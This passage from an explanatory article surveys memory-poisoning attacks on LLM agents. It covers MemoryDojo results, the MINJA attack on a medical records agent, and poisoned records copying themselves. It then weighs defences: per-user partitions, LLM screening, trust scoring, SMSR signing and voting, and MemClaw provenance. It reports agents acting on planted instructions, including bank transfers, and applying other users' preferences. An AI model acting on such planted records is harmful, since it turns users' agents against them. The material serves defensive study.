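The memory systems saved nearly everything, except for Mem0, whose fact extraction sometimes discarded the instruction. Graphiti saved the sessions but returned only short facts from them, so the agent often didn't retrieve the instruction. With the original wording, the agent acted on the instruction in about a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved it, and less often with Mem0.

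A fuller memory helped here too. In a harder test, the tasks came from all four areas and the agent's memory already held about 50 conversations.

| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on | Sequences with at least one harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
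| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

For every system, retrieval and harmful actions were less frequent than in the same mixed tasks without the earlier conversations. But Memora still took harmful actions in 5% of tasks, which meant at least one in nearly half of its sequences, and a single harmful action can do serious damage if it is a bank transfer.

Choosing a more forgetful memory means less accurate answers about earlier conversations. A-MEM and Memora, which retrieved the poison most often, also did best on a final question about those conversations, with 77% and 75% correct against 64% to 70% for the others.

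The instruction also multiplied, because an agent that retrieved it and acted on it could save that action as a new record. In A-MEM, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one such copy, and 63% did when the instruction had the improved wording. *MemoryDojo* follows one agent's memory over time, without separate users, and tests no defences. In a shared memory, though, some of the later tasks and some of the copies would belong to other users.

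Even ordinary summarising can strengthen a false claim. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less.

### Separate memories and ownership checks

The simplest defence against other users' records is to give each user a separate memory. A service with one common store could instead filter each search by owner, or check who owns the returned records before passing them to the model. Like filtering by tenant in a document store, these controls on reading also keep one user's poisoned records out of another's answers.

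Software has to enforce the ownership rule. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received other users' preferences, each clearly labelled with its source. Their instructions gave the current user's preferences priority and allowed the others only as weak hints. The agents still sometimes applied the wrong person's preferences. One case involved a drink that another user had ordered hot, and some coding agents followed another user's naming convention against the current user's rule.

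Partitions also leave some attack routes open. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can hijack an account. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants with fully private memories, where the compromise spreads through files that users create and share with one another. A partition does not stop a user's own agent from reading a poisoned message, which is how the attack in *MemoryDojo* begins.

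### Screening records before the agent saves them

A provider that wants to keep a shared memory could have another model inspect what goes into it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen MINJA's questions, using either a prompt written for this kind of substitution in medical records or a general request to flag anything risky.

| Agent | Flagged by the specific prompt | Flagged by the general prompt | Honest questions flagged by the general prompt |
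|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam agent | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific prompt detected the attack it described very well but detected no others. The general prompt missed most of the shopping and exam attacks, and on MIMIC-III it flagged two-thirds of the honest questions.

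Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score based on several checks, and the results depended heavily on the model doing the checking. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored no new records. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score. The scoring could also check the agent's answers against the test set's correct ones, which a hospital wouldn't have. The system lowered the scores of older records over time, but an attacker can plant new ones just before the victim asks.

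### A guarantee against a few false records

Sharma's method, SMSR, is designed to limit the influence of false records without having to recognise them. Its signing step attaches to each record a code that can only be produced with the service's secret key, and the agent ignores records without a valid code. In the tests, signing stopped every attack by someone who wrote directly to the database. It doesn't stop MINJA, because in that attack the agent itself writes the false record and the service signs it.

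For signed records, SMSR uses random samples and a vote, a relative of the voting across passages in RobustRAG. It retrieves m candidate records and draws k of them at random. The agent answers from that sample, and a judge model labels the answer correct, malicious or neither. SMSR repeats this n times and returns an answer with the most common label. If t of the candidates are false, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

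p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the worst case, a single false record in a sample always produces the malicious answer. The chance that at least half of the samples contain one, and so the limit on the attack's success, is then

δ = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i), for i from n/2 (rounded up) to n

When an agent draws five random samples of five records each from 20 candidates, one of which is false, the probability p that a given sample contains no false record is 0.75. The probability δ that at least three of the five samples contain a false record is 10.4%. With two false records among the candidates, δ rises to 40.2%, and with three it rises to 68.4%.

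The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker has no more than t records among the candidates.
- The memory holds enough honest records to fill the pool of m.
- The key stays secret, and nothing can add a valid signature except the service's own write process.
- A sample without a false record never leads to the malicious answer, and the judge labels every answer correctly.

Sharma tested SMSR on 15 questions about an invented company's policies. With 20 honest records and one false one, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, within the limit. With 10 honest records, it succeeded 37.8% of the time, below the limit of 41.5%. When an attacker planted the record through conversation, as in MINJA, SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

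An attacker can add more than one false record. MINJA's attacker asked 15 questions per victim. If all 15 resulting records reached the pool, Sharma's rule of thumb of about 19 candidates per false record would require 285 candidates, most of which would have little to do with the question.

Random sampling also can't distinguish a lone false record from a lone true one. If only one of 20 candidates contained the answer, a majority of the five samples would include it just 10.4% of the time. Measured accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 90% to 85%, but the memory tested held ten records. SMSR should work much better for lessons that many users have confirmed than for something one nurse discovered last week.

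The judge is a further difficulty, because each test question came with both its true answer and the attacker's false one, and a live service would know neither. In one set of 15 trials, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when identical wordings were counted instead of the judge's labels, compared with 13.3% using labels on the same answers, because the false answers were worded alike and the honest ones varied. With three labels, two malicious answers out of five can also tie for first place, so the guarantee needs a rule that never settles ties in the attacker's favour.

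SMSR takes ten model calls per question instead of one. That might be reasonable before an agent approves a payment, but it is a lot of computation for routine questions.

### Sharing lessons and recording who wrote them

Giving each user a private memory prevents the agent from passing lessons between users, which is the purpose of a shared memory. If a nurse teaches the agent how the hospital's database records transfers, no one else benefits. With 200 private memories, 200 people may have to correct the same mistake. Partitioning memory by ward or department lets members of each group share lessons, but it also exposes them to one another's errors and attacks.

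*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise used in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. MemClaw stores each record with its author, its timestamp, who may read it, and which earlier records it came from. A record may be visible to one agent, a team or a whole tenant. The service checks permission before returning a record and includes the record's history. Several of the researchers work for Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw.

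Tests of the live service with 50 chains of records, each four steps long, traced every record to the right author and found no leaks between separate groups of agents. But when a record was fetched by its identifier, the service enforced only the boundary between tenants and ignored the narrower limits within a tenant. The company fixed this during the study. ChromaDB's flaw also involved fetching by identifier.

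MemClaw may also discard corrections, because it rejects near-duplicates as they arrive and looks for contradictions only afterwards. If a correction changes one number in a false record, the service may reject it as a duplicate and keep the false version.

Knowing who wrote each record would let the provider cap the number of records per author, as in a common document library. The cap would also supply the limit on false records that SMSR assumes. Since authorship doesn't make a record true, the provider could require users in different departments to confirm a lesson before it spreads. Yang and colleagues suggest checking a record again before another user's agent relies on it, and writing new code from the cleaned-up description instead of copying the old program.

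The author's name alone isn't enough, because a poisoned record can be saved under an honest user's name. When the MINJA attack causes EHRAgent to answer a doctor's request wrongly, the agent saves the wrong answer as a record of the doctor's work. The provider needs each record's history to trace that copy to the attacker and to find it during cleanup. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, deleting only the original record left its content recoverable from summaries in roughly 20% of cases. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a similar result for skills that an agent had built from earlier skills. Removing only the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it.

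A hospital could also keep each user's memory private and have staff copy useful lessons into a shared collection. An attacker would then have to get a false lesson past a person. But the hospital would again have to curate a document store, and a lesson would reach other users only after someone had time to read it.
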